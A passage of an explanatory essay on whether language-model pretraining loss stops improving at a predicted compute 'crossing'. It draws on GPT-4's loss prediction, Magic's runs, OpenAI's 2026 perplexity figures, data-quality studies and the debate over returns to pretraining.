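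Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, is almost exactly at the crossing. It had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a validation loss that fell from 3.15 nats after the first billion tokens to 1.85 at the end. The power law predicts 1.65. The 2022 formula predicts 1.99 for a model of that size trained on that much text. The measured loss is between the two predictions, but the team measured it on its own mixture of text, so the comparison doesn't show which formula is more accurate.

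Megatron-Turing NLG was hardly more capable than GPT-3, though it had three times the parameters and used nearly three times the compute, with 10% less text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 87.15% after seeing a few examples, against 86.4% for GPT-3. Later evidence suggests that adding parameters without adding text was bringing smaller gains, but a reader in early 2022 could reasonably have concluded that scaling itself was reaching its limit at about the predicted point.

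### GPT-4's predicted loss

OpenAI's next large model provided a better test of whether anything breaks at the crossing. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using partial results from the run. They trained small models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

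where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. The prediction was highly accurate. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the small models used at most 23 PF-days each, about 1/430 of the crossing. The extrapolation started well below the predicted breakdown point, ended 23 times beyond it and still worked.

OpenAI measured the loss on code from its internal codebase, which the team had kept out of the training set, rather than on English text. Code is more predictable than English and has a different minimum loss. OpenAI also withheld the fitted constants and gave compute only relative to GPT-4.

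Ferbach and colleagues recovered the points from the published graph with circle-detection software and refitted them. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.067 explained 96% of the variation. Adding a floor of about 0.92 bits per word raised that to 99.99%, with an exponent of 0.120 for the part above the floor. The curve covers about ten orders of magnitude, far more than the 2020 fits, and bends gradually. This is good evidence that the loss on code approaches a limit smoothly, as the losses on small images did in 2020, with no sudden stop where two straight lines meet.

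The value of that floor is less certain. Ferbach and colleagues also trained their own models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Fitting the losses with one power law plus a constant gave a floor of 1.05 nats per token. Two power laws plus a constant fitted the same losses better and gave a floor of 0.11. They consider the second form more reliable for extrapolation, but the nearly tenfold difference shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

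### Open models past the crossing

Trinity's developers published the full training-loss graph for a run that passed the predicted breakdown point, and marked where they changed the mixture of training text and the batch size. Changing the mixture moves the loss even if the model is no better, so the graph can't clearly show whether the loss was levelling off.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) offers a more useful comparison. Magic, a company that builds coding models, trained a series of networks with the same recipe and measured their losses, in bits per byte, on text excluded from training. The runs are spaced about a factor of ten apart in compute, and the largest used between one and two times the compute at the predicted crossing.

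| Run | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10²¹ operations | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| About 10²² | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| About 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| About 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |

The loss kept falling in all three columns. The first two steps each lowered it by 9 to 16%, close to the 11% that the 2020 compute law predicts for ten times the compute. The last step lowered it by only 4 to 9%. That might be the start of a bend, caused by a floor or by too little text, but the last step may also have added less compute than the others. Magic describes it as tenfold, while the costs it quotes, $0.5 million and $4 million, imply eightfold. Magic also made these measurements itself, on its own product.

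The four largest runs in the table all have losses on research papers well below the crossing at 0.57 bits per character. Research papers differ from web pages, and these models may have had longer contexts than the 1,024 tokens used in 2020. Still, models now predict at least one kind of written English better than would be possible if 0.57 were the entropy of text in general.

The comparison is also evidence against a fixed amount of compute at which progress stops. By Magic's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, took about 50 times the compute of the Magic run that matched it on code. DeepSeek's run used roughly nine times the compute of the predicted crossing and Magic's used less than the crossing, but they reached about the same loss. The crossing was calculated for the training methods of 2020, and better methods reach the same loss with much less compute.

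### OpenAI publishes its losses again

For more than three years after the GPT-4 report, leading laboratories disclosed almost nothing comparable. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers share these losses as a measure of progress. OpenAI reported the log-perplexity (another name for cross-entropy loss) of its pretrained models, before any further training: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models.

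In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on the same held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

The loss fell faster after the slow years, so those years were not the approach to a floor. Raschka (2026) read the data the same way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would lower the loss by about 8% a year under the 2020 compute law. OpenAI's loss fell by roughly 2% a year before the speed-up and 17% a year after it. These rates can't be used to test the law directly, because OpenAI did not say how much compute each model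 used.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the possibility that the figures do not correct for a new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, the higher loss per token would make progress between 2023 and 2025 look slower than it was. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the set of held-out code is small. And since it is code, the published series can't show how close any model is to the entropy of English.

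### Whether text ran short

The crossing predicted in 2020 assumed about a trillion training tokens. Trinity's developers used 10 trillion even for a model with a billion active parameters, so the supply of text did not run out at the level that had worried people. Laboratories have trained on well over a trillion tokens since DeepMind's 2022 results persuaded them to use more of their compute on text.

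The quality of the text may have mattered as much as the amount. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained combinations of a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different collections are not comparable. Over the period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest of these runs used 10¹⁹ operations, almost 90,000 times fewer than the crossing, so the ratio might not hold at large scale. But a gain of that size would let a laboratory improve a model a good deal without more tokens. The 2020 data law leaves out this option because it counts every token alike.

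Liu argues that loss falls with the number of training steps, and that the amount of text is not the real constraint. In his theory, each step needs only a good estimate of the direction in which to change the parameters. Once a collection is large, varied and clean enough to provide that, repeating it should keep lowering the loss. If so, the data law partly reflects how long the networks trained. Fits to published losses support the theory, but those losses mostly come from runs that used each text once, so they can't separate the effect of new text from that of extra steps.

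High-quality text may still become scarce. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) lists the supply of such text as one of the things that could hold back larger training runs.

### Whether ability stopped growing

Models kept improving well past the predicted point. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. It solved 67.0% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI had predicted part of the HumanEval result from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

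Later models scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 about 126, GPT-5, released in August 2025, 150, and GPT-6 Astra, on a page from September 2026, 167. It also found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In late November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form a computer can check.

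For much of this period, models' abilities improved while their loss changed little. OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but scores on the capabilities index rose by about 24 points. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

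Later training uses reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Reasoning models learn this way to write out long chains of intermediate steps, which takes more compute per answer. The entropy of text limits how well any model can predict what people wrote, but not how often it can find a correct proof or a working program, so a model that had reached that limit on English text could still improve at both.

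Epoch AI estimated that new methods for the later stages of training could let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for everything after it. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training with the new methods matches the performance of spending $200 million and $2 million with the old ones. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

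### The dispute over the returns to pretraining

The argument over whether larger pretraining runs are still worthwhile began in late 2024, when press reports said that OpenAI's newest model had fallen short of the company's hopes. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* argued that both sides had a point. The loss was still falling as the scaling laws predicted, but ordinary chatbot users noticed less and less difference. The author had heard from inside the labs that the curves were starting to bend slightly and that more spending was straightening them out, but nothing to suggest that the laws were failing.

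GPT-5 seemed to settle the matter for the sceptics, because OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer calculated in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the old hundredfold increase per generation would have required about 10²⁷ operations, more than a thousand times the predicted breakdown point. Grok 4 did have a very large training run, but it scored 147 on the capabilities index, below GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, while other laboratories were investing in better algorithms.

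Others thought laboratories had only found a cheaper way to improve models for the time being. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead". Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because reinforcement learning was giving unusually good returns and there was pressure to release a model quickly. Reinforcement learning had started from a tiny share of the budget, so developers could multiply spending on it many times at little cost until it became a large part of the total. Epoch AI therefore expected the next generation to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

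The losses that OpenAI published in 2026 support this second view, since they began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3. But compute may not have been the cause, because better text and better training methods also lower the loss. OpenAI hasn't published the compute used to train each model, so nobody outside the company can separate the three effects. Ord's argument that each further reduction in loss requires far too much compute is therefore still untested for these models.
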